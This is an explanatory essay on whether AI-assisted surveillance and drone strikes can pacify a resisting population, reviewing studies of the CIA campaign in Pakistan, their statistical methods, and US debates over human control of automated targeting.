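# Can automated surveillance and strikes pacify a resisting population?

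## What pacification means and how far the machinery is automated

Pacification is a lasting end to organised resistance. Governments have sought it in colonies, in occupied countries and in their own provinces, and for most of history it took soldiers, police and officials living among the people they ruled. Aircraft offered a cheaper way. In the 1920s Britain used Royal Air Force bombers for much of the policing of rural Iraq, and since 2001 the United States has used armed drones to hunt militants in countries where it had few troops or none. The idea is to watch a population from a distance, find the people who lead or carry out resistance, and kill them. Artificial intelligence has revived the idea because software can watch far more people than human analysts can.

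Scholars disagree about whether surveillance and strikes can pacify a population, even in the campaign they have studied most, the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan. Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, count three studies that found a fall in militant violence and three that found the strikes may have been counterproductive. Other writers think that no number of strikes can replace control on the ground. Still others expect past results to stop mattering under full automation, meaning a system in which machines watch, identify, decide and use force with no human needed at any step. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by success.

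### What would count as success

A fall in attacks is the easiest outcome to count, but it is the weakest evidence of pacification. Attacks can fall by the same amount whether an armed group has lost its bomb-maker or is resting its fighters before an offensive. The fall indicates pacification only if the organisation behind the attacks fails to recover.

Outward compliance goes further. People pay their taxes, carry identity cards and stay away from demonstrations because they expect to be punished otherwise. This can last for decades, and it may be enough for a ruler who wants only quiet. But nobody watching from outside, including the ruler, can tell how far people actually accept his rule. The economist Timur Kuran called hiding one's real views under pressure "preference falsification", and used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and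 then fell within months.

People accept a ruler's authority when they obey because they think the ruler has some right to be there, or at least that the alternatives are worse. They would keep obeying if no one were watching. Surveys measure this acceptance badly in the places where it matters. Saeed and Spagat report that critics of one poll in Pakistan's tribal areas argued that respondents feared retaliation from militants if they did not oppose drone strikes.

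A resisting population is pacified when it stops organising against its rulers and does not resume for years, even if it still hates them. Pacification therefore doesn't require consent, but it does require more than a brief drop in attacks. A study that counts attacks in the weeks after a strike can be sound and still not show whether the population has been pacified.

Resistance also takes several forms. An insurgency is a campaign of armed attacks by a group that hides among civilians. It depends on a fairly small number of fighters, some of them hard to replace, and drone campaigns have mostly targeted this kind of resistance. Mass protest is open and relies on many people taking part. Killing a few organisers may achieve little if the crowd forms without them, and firing on the crowd has sometimes turned soldiers against their own government.

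Everyday non-cooperation is the quietest kind of resistance. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), based on fieldwork in a Malaysian village, the political scientist James C. Scott described foot-dragging, feigned ignorance, petty theft and sabotage among peasants who were in no position to rebel. Most of this needs no organisation, and much of it could continue in a pacified country. It threatens the ruler once people coordinate it, as in a tax boycott or a general strike. Missiles are then of little use, because the ruler needs the railway workers alive to run the trains.

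### Whom to punish, and how to know

*The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, starts from the premise that threats work on people who believe that obeying will keep them safe. The book therefore distinguishes selective violence, which targets particular people for what they did, from indiscriminate violence, which targets people for where they live or who they are. If an army burns a village because rebels passed through it, the villager who refused to feed the rebels loses as much as the one who fed them. Both may conclude that they would be safer with the rebels, who have guns.

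The effect of violence depends on how it looks to the people who live near it. If the neighbours don't know why a drone killed a certain man, or think the reason was false, they learn nothing from the strike about how to stay alive, even if the commander knows exactly why it happened.

Selective violence therefore needs information, and in Kalyvas's account most of it comes from civilians who inform on one another. They do so where they expect protection from revenge, usually where one side already has a good deal of control. The case for surveillance technology is that if cameras, intercepted phones and drones could supply the names, a power could be selective in places it doesn't control.

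Such a power lacks what Scott's later book, *Seeing Like a State* (1998), calls legibility. Legibility is how well a power knows who lives in an area, where they are and how they are connected. States built it up over centuries with censuses, land registers and fixed surnames, largely to tax and conscript people. Phones and cameras now produce a version of it as a by-product of daily life, without any officials in the village. These records can show where a man slept and whom he called, but a person or a program still has to infer whose side he is on.

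### From sensor to strike in late 2026

Armed forces call the sequence from sensing through identification and decision to strike a "kill chain". As of late 2026, machines do most of the sensing, a good share of the identification and much of the staff work around the decision. US officials say people still make every choice to use force. The best public record is American and mostly concerns war against another state, where many targets are airfields and launchers, and hunting individuals in a town is harder.

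Sensors collect more data than people can review. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, set out to merge live data from drones, radar, satellites and text, and trained its algorithms on drone video until they could identify vehicles and people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that its early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The programme's best-known product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines the feeds on a digital map. Every US regional command already uses the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and it is due to receive stable long-term funding under a March memo.

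Identification involves two tasks. The first is telling a truck from a tractor, which computer vision systems now do routinely. The second is telling a militant from a farmer who drives the same truck. A camera can't see that difference, so software has to infer it from behaviour, such as the routes a person takes, the houses they visit and the people they meet. Analysts call this pattern-of-life analysis. Countries other than the United States are also building such tools. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) groups Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender and several Chinese experiments with Maven, because all of them sort intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting.

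Automation has most changed the step between a list of possible targets and an order to fire. Staff used to rank the targets, match each one to a weapon and a unit, and write the messages by hand. Software can now suggest the rankings and matches, then draft, format and send the messages. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven for this in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, 20 people in the corps were doing the targeting work that, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

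In 2026 the United States used such tools in a large war with Iran. Its forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds. Individual decisions may have taken longer, because many people work in parallel in such a campaign and planners can study fixed sites long beforehand, but human approval still has to keep up with that overall pace. By June the Pentagon had a tool built on AI agents that was meant to offer commanders new target options "within seconds", according to Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

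The strike was the first step to be automated. Some guided missiles steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems went further in the 1980s. Once operators switched on the automatic mode, these systems could engage incoming missiles and aircraft without a further command. A fast object in the sky is much easier to classify than a person in a market, but people have still made terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard.

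US policy classifies weapons by the operator's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a human as "in the loop" if the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, "on the loop" if the weapon selects targets itself but a person can watch and halt it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. US policy does not ban weapons of the last type, though as of March 2026 they were "not yet in widespread development".

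This scheme describes how a weapon operates once someone has switched it on. Full automation of the whole chain would go well beyond that, because nobody would need to choose the place, the time or the kind of person to look for. The rules also demand little. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can satisfy this by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own, according to a separate note by the Congressional Research Service (2026). Britain's phrase is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. Neither is defined numerically. CNN reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but puts no explicit limit on where in the chain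 they may use AI.

Admiral Brad Cooper, writing during the Iran campaign, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time a system asks a person to approve or veto a particular strike, it is far too late. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress at a hearing in September. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, rejects the whole vocabulary of humans "in" or "on" the loop because it sets no threshold for how much the human must do, and because whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on it if the task is keeping a distance. The critics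 are right at least that a person who approves what software has found, ranked and matched to a weapon is a check on the process, but may be a weak one.

American rules are also changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which it has not published. According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which recounts Bloomberg's reporting, a human operator starts each action under current procedure, while the new doctrine envisages AI starting some steps under a human supervisor. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the same month a Senate committee backed a bill that would require systems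 to let operators intervene and to keep records of how they selected targets, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang also reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 2 December Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a command devoted to autonomous weapons, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before.

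### Why cause is hard to measure

None of this shows whether strikes reduce resistance. Simple counts of strikes and attacks can't show it either, because commanders send drones where there is already violence. Saeed and Spagat describe two ways such counts can mislead. Pakistani intelligence agencies pointed the CIA to militants who had carried out attacks in Pakistan, so attacks could lead to strikes, and not only the other way around. A third factor, such as the size of an armed group or infighting, could also affect both.

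Researchers have three main tools against this, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a government starts flying drones over a hill district and carries out an average of three strikes a month there, but does neither in a plains district.

| Average attacks per month | Year before strikes | Year with strikes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill district (struck) | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Plains district (not struck) | 6 | 10 | +4 |

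**Fixed effects** give each district its own baseline, so they compare the hill district with itself a year earlier. Anything constant about the district, such as its mountains or its border, drops out. By this comparison, attacks fell by 2. Comparing districts in the second year alone would suggest that strikes cause violence, because there were 18 attacks where there were strikes and 10 where there were none.

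That still ignores whatever else changed between the two years. **Difference-in-differences** estimates the effect of those other changes from the plains district, where attacks rose by 4 without any strikes. Without strikes, attacks in the hill district would presumably also have risen by 4, from 20 to 24. It had 18, so the strikes prevented an estimated 6 attacks a month, or 2 per strike.

The estimate depends on that "presumably", which assumes that attacks would have risen or fallen equally in both districts without the drones. If the government sent the drones because informants had warned of an offensive that would have brought the hills to 30 attacks a month, the strikes prevented 12 of them. If it instead sent them after an unusually bad year and attacks were going to fall anyway, the method wrongly attributes that fall to the strikes.

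An **instrumental variable** is an outside factor that changes the number of strikes and affects later violence only through them. Cloud cover is a natural candidate because drones need to see their targets. Suppose half the months in the second year are clear, with 5 strikes and 14 attacks each, and half are cloudy, with 1 strike and 22 attacks each. Each clear month has 4 more strikes and 8 fewer attacks than a cloudy one, which again gives 2 attacks prevented per strike. Because the insurgency doesn't affect the weather, this estimate doesn't depend on why the government picked the hills. Saeed and Spagat use cloud cover, rainfall and the closure of a drone base as instruments.

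The method's weak point is its assumption that weather affects attacks only through strikes. If bad weather also keeps ambush parties at home, and so prevents 4 attacks in every cloudy month, then without strikes the clear months would have had 4 more attacks than the cloudy ones, and each strike actually prevented 3 attacks. The method also measures the effect of adding one more strike to a campaign that is already under way. Militants who change houses every night because a drone might come do so in cloudy months too. Comparing clear months with cloudy ones therefore largely misses this anticipatory effect, a change in behaviour caused by fear of strikes rather than by their damage.

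## The view that surveillance and strikes suppress armed groups

Fear of being struck is central to the case for drones, and comparisons of clear months with cloudy ones largely miss it. Supporters point out that an armed group depends on bomb-makers and commanders who take years to train and who have to meet, travel, send messages and sleep somewhere. A power that can find them and strike within hours makes all of that dangerous, even where it has no troops. Some of the group's best people die, and the rest spend much of their time hiding.

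Supporters rarely expect drones to defeat an armed group by themselves. In *Were Drone Strikes Effective?*, Loidolt (2022) knew of nobody who had claimed that strikes alone would defeat al-Qaeda. But American leaders have treated drones as a substitute for a ground war. The day after the last US soldier left Afghanistan in 2021, President Joe Biden promised to keep fighting terrorism there and added, "We just don't need to fight a ground war to do it." Eleven months later, a CIA drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri (Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022, *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*).

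The view also challenges Kalyvas, who ties selective violence to control on the ground. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) argue that drones break this link because they can watch a particular person and then kill him where the government has no presence.

### The campaign in Pakistan

The CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan began on 17 June 2004, when a missile killed a Taliban commander named Nek Mohammed. Almost all of it took place in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, or FATA, a mountainous region of more than three million people on the Afghan border. Pakistan governed FATA much as the British had, through local chiefs and with few officials of its own. Al-Qaeda's leaders took refuge there after the US invasion of Afghanistan. The CIA also targeted the Haqqani network, which fought on both sides of the border, and the Pakistan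 Taliban, an alliance that some 40 militant leaders formed in 2007 and that aimed to overthrow the Pakistani government.

Johnston and Sarbahi count only six US drone strikes in Pakistan up to the end of 2006 and five in 2007. In 2008 the United States loosened its rules and sent more drones. Strikes rose to about 120 in 2010, then fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) attributes 48 strikes to President George W. Bush, 353 to Barack Obama and 13 to Donald Trump, with none on record since mid-2018.

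Pakistan helped, mostly in secret. After a strike in January 2006, a foreign ministry official in Islamabad suggested the missile had probably come from across the Afghan border. Meanwhile, according to Mir's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Pakistani intelligence gave the CIA extensive covert support against al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban. Armed drones flew from nearby bases.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan* publishes the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's totals of 430 strikes and 2,515 to 4,026 deaths, including 424 to 969 civilians. Zenko (2014) averaged three tracking organisations' estimates up to June 2014 and arrived at 2,878 deaths, 376 of them civilian. The US government released little information, so the trackers had to add up news reports of individual strikes, as Columbia Law School explains, and reporters often could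 not reliably tell whether the dead were militants or civilians. Supporters of the campaign think of cases like one in Ansari's *Precise and Popular* (2022), in which a missile hit the top floor of a two-storey bakery in North Waziristan and killed four al-Qaeda members.

### Fewer attacks in the weeks with strikes

Attacks in FATA began climbing in mid-2007 and peaked in early 2009, while strikes became frequent only in the autumn of 2008. Anyone who plotted the two together would see more drones alongside more violence, but much of the violence came first. Johnston and Sarbahi therefore compared much smaller units. For each of FATA's seven districts, called agencies, and each week from January 2007 to September 2011, they counted the drone strikes and the attacks on civilians and other non-combatants. That gave them 1,729 agency-weeks, to which they fitted this equation:

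y_it = α_i + θ_t + βx_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the level of attacks in agency i in week t, and x_it is the number of strikes there that week. The term α_i is the agency's fixed effect, θ_t accounts for anything that affected all seven agencies in the same week, such as a religious festival or heavy snow, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The goal is to estimate β, the change in attacks associated with one more strike.

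β measures cause only if the timing of strikes has nothing to do with how many attacks militants would otherwise have carried out. Over a year that is clearly false, since the CIA sent drones where the militants were. Johnston and Sarbahi argue that it is close to true from one week to the next. Clouds might hide the target. The drone that found him might be unarmed and have to call for another, or commanders might need the aircraft in a different country. The official who had to approve the strike might be off duty, or the target might never step clear of other people. Any of these could push a strike from this week to next, and none of them depends on what the militants were planning.

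On average, an agency suffered 0.88 militant attacks a week. In weeks with a strike it suffered 0.68, just under a quarter fewer. With one additional strike, the number of people militants killed or wounded fell from about 2.8 a week to 1.7, though Johnston and Sarbahi think this probably overstates what drones could achieve. Attacks fell further when a strike killed a senior militant. Militants did not seem to be moving their violence to neighbouring areas. Attacks also fell within 25 kilometres of a struck agency, and Johnston and Sarbahi found no statistically significant rise at any distance up to 150 kilometres.

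Johnston and Sarbahi are much more cautious about how long the fall in attacks lasted. If militants regularly postponed attacks after a strike instead of cancelling them, attacks would have rebounded in the following weeks. Johnston and Sarbahi looked up to five weeks ahead and found no clear rebound or lasting fall, as the estimates were mostly small and pointed in different directions. They write that their findings give no basis for concluding that the effect lasts beyond the week of the strike. They describe the benefit as tactical, and infer that a government relying on drones may have to keep up the pressure continually.

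Their design could also understate the effect of drone strikes. If a strike in North Waziristan frightens militants in all seven agencies into staying at home, attacks fall everywhere in the same week. θ_t absorbs that fall, and β does not capture it. The method can detect only the extra effect in the place that was struck. If drone campaigns work mainly by spreading general fear, researchers would have to study the campaign as a whole to measure its effect.

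### Legibility and speed

Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, found that al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban built up their bases, recruited heavily and made useful local alliances between 2004 and 2007, even though the CIA already had armed drones over Pakistan. From 2008 to 2014, both groups lost bases, suffered high rates of desertion and quarrelled internally. There were far more strikes in this second period, but Mir argues that a force can strike often, and hit the right people, only if it has two capabilities that the United States largely lacked before 2008.

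Mir calls the first "legibility", in roughly Scott's sense. It came from population records that Pakistan shared, large-scale interception of communications, and drones that watched an area long enough to establish what normal life there looked like. The second is speed in exploiting leads. Militants keep moving, so information about where one is sleeping soon goes out of date. Speed requires enough analysts to process the information, officials close to the operation with the authority to approve a strike, and an armed aircraft within reach.

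Gathering more leads and acting on them faster multiply each other's effect. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all leads go stale each day. A force that gets 40 good leads a month and takes three days to act on each can use only 5 of them. If it doubles its leads to 80 but still takes three days, it can use 10. If it keeps its 40 leads and acts in one day, it can use 20, and if it does both, it can use 40. A government that buys surveillance drones but sends every decision to the capital may get very little for its money.

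Yemen is Mir's contrasting case. The United States struck al-Qaeda's branch there too, but it did not keep the targeted regions under continuous aerial surveillance until 2013. The Yemeni state could offer little help, and the rules for approving strikes were strict. Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025) recount in *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* that the branch went on the offensive between 2010 and 2012 and captured territory in several parts of the country. Strikes increased in response and peaked in 2012, when the Yemeni government was fighting to retake the territory. The Obama administration nonetheless promoted a "Yemen model" of combining drones with local allies.

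The comparison fits the theory, but other differences between the two countries, or between periods in one country, could also explain the results. Pakistan's army, for example, launched a major offensive in South Waziristan in 2009, which put pressure on the same groups. Mir's dissertation, *Explaining Effectiveness in Modern Counterinsurgency* (2018), extends the argument to Punjab, Kashmir, Malaya, Kenya, Iraq and Pakistan's own campaign in its north-west. It challenges the common belief that a government has to win over civilians to beat an insurgency. But those campaigns had large numbers of soldiers and police on the ground. In Malaya and Kenya, the British moved hundreds of thousands of people into guarded villages, a very direct way to make a population legible. These cases support the claim that legibility matters more than popularity, but they are much weaker evidence that a power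 can achieve legibility from the air.

### What fear did to al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, estimated the effect of the whole programme instead of single strikes. In the year before it began, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. They associate the programme with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month, so it may have roughly halved the number of attacks. They conclude that damage from the strikes cannot fully explain a fall this large, and that anticipatory effects played a prominent part.

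A rough calculation suggests that fear may even account for most of the effect. At the height of the campaign there were about ten strikes a month. If each prevented 0.2 attacks that week, as Johnston and Sarbahi's figures imply, together they prevented about 2 attacks a month, well short of 9 to 13. The two pairs of researchers counted different kinds of attack, and some of the gap could be delayed damage, such as the loss of a commander whose absence matters only months later. Even so, deaths alone seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

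Al-Qaeda's letters give some idea of how the fear worked. American commandos seized them in the May 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and Loidolt read more than 400 of the Arabic documents, about 250 of them correspondence among senior leaders. In 2006 one of those leaders, Sheikh Saeed, told bin Laden that the more carefully the group followed its security precautions, the less work it got done. For several years the leaders chose work over precautions. They received visitors, met their allies and ran training courses, and one operative remembered moving around as freely as in Kandahar under the Taliban.

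That changed in April 2010, when Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, ordered a halt to meetings. That summer Attiya Abd al-Rahman, a senior leader in Waziristan, proposed suspending much of al-Qaeda's activity there, and bin Laden agreed. By early 2011 Attiya was writing that "any message and any movement is danger" and warning that the next letter might take two or three months. The restrictions also delayed a transfer of $1 million to the group and the release of one of bin Laden's recordings.

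Fear and losses made each other worse. Al-Qaeda replaced most of its dead without much trouble at first, but the branch that planned attacks abroad began to run short of competent people in 2008. By late 2010 Attiya was running that branch on top of his own job, which already overwhelmed him. He once reported ten deaths in a single letter and named no replacements. Training new leaders takes meetings and travel, which the group had just restricted. In January 2011 bin Laden approved a complete withdrawal from the tribal areas.

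The Pakistan Taliban and al-Qaeda also began to distrust their own members, because an accurate strike suggested that someone had informed. In fieldwork that included interviews with surviving mid-level members of both groups, Mir found that leaders and ordinary fighters suspected each other of spying for the drones. The survivors described desertions and shortages of men, which they attributed to the strain of living under surveillance. The groups suspected new volunteers too, so they had trouble using even the recruits they could get. Mir therefore doubts that the strikes caused much blowback. Shah (2018), in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, objects that the claim of blowback rests mainly on anecdotes and unreliable reports, though other researchers have found more violence after strikes.

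Loidolt's evidence is unusually direct because al-Qaeda's leaders were writing in secret and had less reason to hide their difficulties than they would in public. It also suggests that the campaign worked more slowly and less completely than Mir's account does. Mir dates the groups' decline from 2008, but al-Qaeda's leaders were still describing conditions in the tribal areas as good in 2009. The serious restrictions came six years after the first strike and about two years into the intense phase. Even then, the leaders kept a good deal of control. They sent a German operative to lead 15 fighters against Bagram airfield in Afghanistan in May 2010, and they were still directing a plot against oil tankers in early 2011. Money was also short, which may explain some of the indiscipline. Al-Qaeda planned for most of the men who left Waziristan to go to other parts of Pakistan and Afghanistan,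 and intended to carry on there.

### Eighteen countries

Most of this evidence comes from one campaign in one region, but Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied terrorism between 2001 and 2019 in all eighteen countries that had obtained armed drones. They examined both acquiring and using drones, and found that armed drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. They conclude that drones can be effective "in some cases".

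One of their methods was a two-way fixed effects model, which has the same structure as Johnston and Sarbahi's equation, with countries in place of agencies. It removes permanent differences between countries and the effects of events that affected all of them equally at the same time. It can't remove the effects of other changes in a country around the time it acquired drones. A government that buys armed drones during a terrorism crisis probably also hires more police, buys better equipment for intercepting communications and asks its allies for help. If terrorism then falls, the model may count the whole decline as an effect of the drones. The argument about clouds and absent officials doesn't apply here, because the year in which a country acquires armed drones isn't an accident.

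Countries also got their drones at different times, which creates a subtler problem. The econometrician Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that two-way fixed effects models partly use early adopters as the comparison group for late ones. Suppose two countries would each have 100 attacks a year without drones. The early adopter already has drones, and the late adopter gets them in the second year, when its drones prevent 10 attacks there.

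| Effect of drones in the early adopter | Early adopter's attacks | Late adopter's attacks | Estimated effect | True effect in the late adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 90, then 80 | 100, then 90 | 0 | −10 |
| Wears off | 90, then 100 | 100, then 90 | −20 | −10 |

If the benefit of drones grows with time, this comparison hides it. If the benefit wears off, the comparison makes drones look twice as good as they are, because it counts the early adopter's relapse as a rise that the late adopter avoided. This is a problem for studying pacification, which depends on whether the benefit lasts. Schwartz and his colleagues also used several other estimation strategies, so their result doesn't depend on this one alone.

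Their count of terrorism is also an imperfect measure of pacification, because it covers the countries that own drones. When a government strikes rebels in its own provinces, the count includes the violence it is trying to stop. But when the United States strikes people in Waziristan, a fall in terrorism in America would show that Americans are safer and reveal little about whether Waziristan is pacified.

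### What automation would add

If Mir's theory is right, automation should help, because it should raise both legibility and speed. Software can go through the intercepted calls and drone video of a whole province at once. It can also shorten most of the delays on which Johnston and Sarbahi's study depends. An armed drone could replace an unarmed one that has to wait for help, and fully automated strikes would not depend on officials' working hours. Johnston and Sarbahi concluded in 2016 that remote surveillance and targeting could make up for a government's lack of physical presence.

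The gains from speed will probably run out before the gains from better information. In the illustration above, a force with 80 leads a month can use 40 of them if it acts within a day and about 78 if it acts within an hour. Acting within a few seconds would add at most two more, so for a force that is already fast, nearly all further progress has to come from better information about who is who.

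Fear might grow faster than the number of strikes. A militant in 2010 could hope that the drone overhead was watching someone else. If he believed that machines watched everyone constantly and could act on whatever they saw, he might give up meetings and phone calls even if no missile was ever fired. Kalyvas's argument implies that this deterrent works only if staying away from the group also keeps him safe.

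In Pakistan, the CIA also got population records and leads from a functioning intelligence service that knew the area, and automation may not be able to supply these. Johnston and Sarbahi note reports that strikes on particular people relied on strong networks of informants. They think that phone tracking and drones have reduced the need for human sources, but it is uncertain by how much. This matters a great deal to an occupier that has no friendly government to ask for intelligence.

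Mir identifies a further limit that better technology would not remove. Strikes can break up an armed group, but a local partner must then move in and establish the state's authority. Mir judges that Obama's policy was sufficient in Pakistan because the state was fairly capable and its army followed up the drone strikes with ground operations. *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023) describes how the United States adopted the same division of labour elsewhere after Iraq and Afghanistan, relying on partner forces to defeat local groups and using drones to supplement their efforts. During Trump's first term, Mir warned that this approach would not be enough in Afghanistan because the government was too weak to hold territory even if strikes badly damaged its enemies. The government collapsed in August 2021.

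On the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2024), Mir advised against thinking in terms of victory or defeat. He called counterterrorism "a domain in which warfare is likely to be unending" and recommended that governments manage militant groups. That is a defensible aim for a country trying to prevent attacks on its own cities, but it falls short of pacification. Militant violence later returned in Pakistan, and by 2025 the state was running its own drone campaign inside its borders.

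## The view that strikes provoke more violence than they prevent

Critics of the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan think the strikes caused more attacks than they prevented. They use "blowback" to mean violence or recruitment that a strike causes. They can accept that drones frightened al-Qaeda and disrupted its work, but they argue that drones also enraged people outside the armed groups, and that some of those people took up arms.

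Strikes could provoke more violence than they prevent even if they drove very few people to join the militants. Pakistan had about 180 million people at the height of the drone campaign. If news of a strike angers one person in a million enough to volunteer, the militants gain 180 recruits. According to Saeed and Spagat, a drone strike in Pakistan killed between six and nine people on average, while a suicide bombing killed about 13 and injured 43. A strike that kills several militants but leads to one extra suicide bombing may therefore increase violence overall.

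Opinion polls can't settle whether strikes provoke more violence than they prevent. When Shah asked residents of North Waziristan whether drone strikes created new militants, 71% said no and 8% said yes. Saeed and Spagat object that the sample leaned towards elders, lawyers and officials, whom the Taliban often targeted. But even a perfect poll wouldn't answer the question if only a tiny minority retaliates. One Pakistani said that after a drone strike killed his neighbour's mother, two sisters and seven-year-old brother, the neighbour filled his car with explosives and drove it into an army convoy. The Pakistan Taliban also described some attacks as retaliation for drone strikes, including one on a police academy in Lahore in March 2009. However, armed groups have a motive to cite a grievance for attacks they would have carried out anyway, so critics need evidence that strikes cause attacks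 to increase.

### Windy days in Waziristan

Armed drones are light, and strong wind can keep them on the ground. An empty Predator weighs a quarter as much as an F-16 fighter, and one US military guide gives 15 knots as the most crosswind that a typical drone can handle. Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, therefore used wind as an instrumental variable to study 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016. They describe the method at length in an earlier draft, *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019). It has two steps:

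Strikes on day t = a + b × (wind gusts on day t) + controls + error

Average daily attacks, days t+1 to t+7 = c + d × (predicted strikes on day t) + controls + error

The first equation predicts the number of strikes from gusts in Miran Shah, the main town of North Waziristan, where 71% of the strikes took place. The second uses this predicted number, instead of the actual one, to explain terrorist attacks across Pakistan in the following week. The controls include recent attacks, Pakistani military operations, the month, the day of the week, Ramadan and a straight-line trend over time. If wind affects attacks only by stopping drones, d is the effect of one strike.

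An ordinary regression on the actual strikes found almost no relationship with later attacks. Using wind as the instrument, the draft estimated d at 4.4 extra attacks a day. Mahmood and Jetter attribute the difference to factors researchers can't observe. For example, militants who are quarrelling or choosing a new leader travel more and attack less. They are also easier to hit during those weeks, so in an ordinary regression the strikes appear to cause a lull that would have happened anyway. The draft attributes 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in those years, and 2,964 deaths, to drone strikes. The published article puts these figures at up to 19% and more than 3,000.

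Most of the extra attacks were bombings and armed assaults, which take less planning than kidnappings and assassinations. Attacks did not drop back within 60 days, so militants apparently did more than carry out planned attacks early. Mahmood and Jetter also found that strikes led to more anti-American protests and more Google searches for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video". Articles about drones in a leading English-language newspaper began to express more anger, though also more positive emotion. Someone who searches for "jihad" may only be following the news, so the protests are better evidence of anger than the searches are of radicalisation.

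All these results depend on using wind as an instrument for strikes, which is doubtful. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, re-ran the study for the Institute for Replication, which checks published research. They reproduced every result, and the main finding survived three of their four further checks. In the other check, they added year fixed effects, which give each year its own baseline, and the link between wind and strikes disappeared. The F-statistic, a measure of that link's strength that researchers usually want to be above 10, fell from 19 to 1. The estimated effect of a strike went from 2.9 extra attacks a day to 3.7 fewer, with a margin of error so wide that the true effect could be large in either direction. In 2013 and 2014, drones seem to have struck more often on windy days, not less often.

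The method is supposed to use chance changes in the weather from one day to the next, but pooling data from different years can mix in other causes. Suppose a calm year has 10 strikes and 100 attacks a month, and a windy year has 2 strikes and 60 attacks a month. Within each year, drones strike as often on windy days as on calm ones. If researchers pool the two years, wind seems to have prevented 8 strikes and 40 attacks a month, so each strike seems to cause 5 attacks. Yet the wind prevented no strikes, and the attacks may have fallen because of an army offensive. In Pakistan, the years with less wind did tend to have more strikes, but those years also differed in American policy, the strength of the Pakistan Taliban and what the army was doing. The straight-line trend in the original study can't capture a campaign that grew until 2010 and then shrank.

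The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. If each strike led to an extra 4.4 attacks a day for a week, or about 31 in total, 420 strikes would have caused nearly 13,000 attacks, but Pakistan suffered only 11,461 in the whole period. The draft's figure of 16% counts only one day of each strike's week-long effect. Even the published estimate of 2.9 a day would mean that drones caused about three quarters of all attacks. It seems more likely that wind is a proxy for some change that lasted much longer than a day. Haddad and colleagues showed that wind is too weak an instrument to reveal what the strikes did, though they did not show that drone strikes are harmless.

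### Clouds, rain and a closed airbase

Saeed and Spagat also tried wind, but found that it predicted strikes less well than cloud, rain and the closure of Shamsi, a drone base in the province of Balochistan. Pakistan made the Americans leave the base in late 2011, after NATO forces accidentally killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border checkpoint. That decision disrupted drone operations for reasons that had little to do with suicide bombers.

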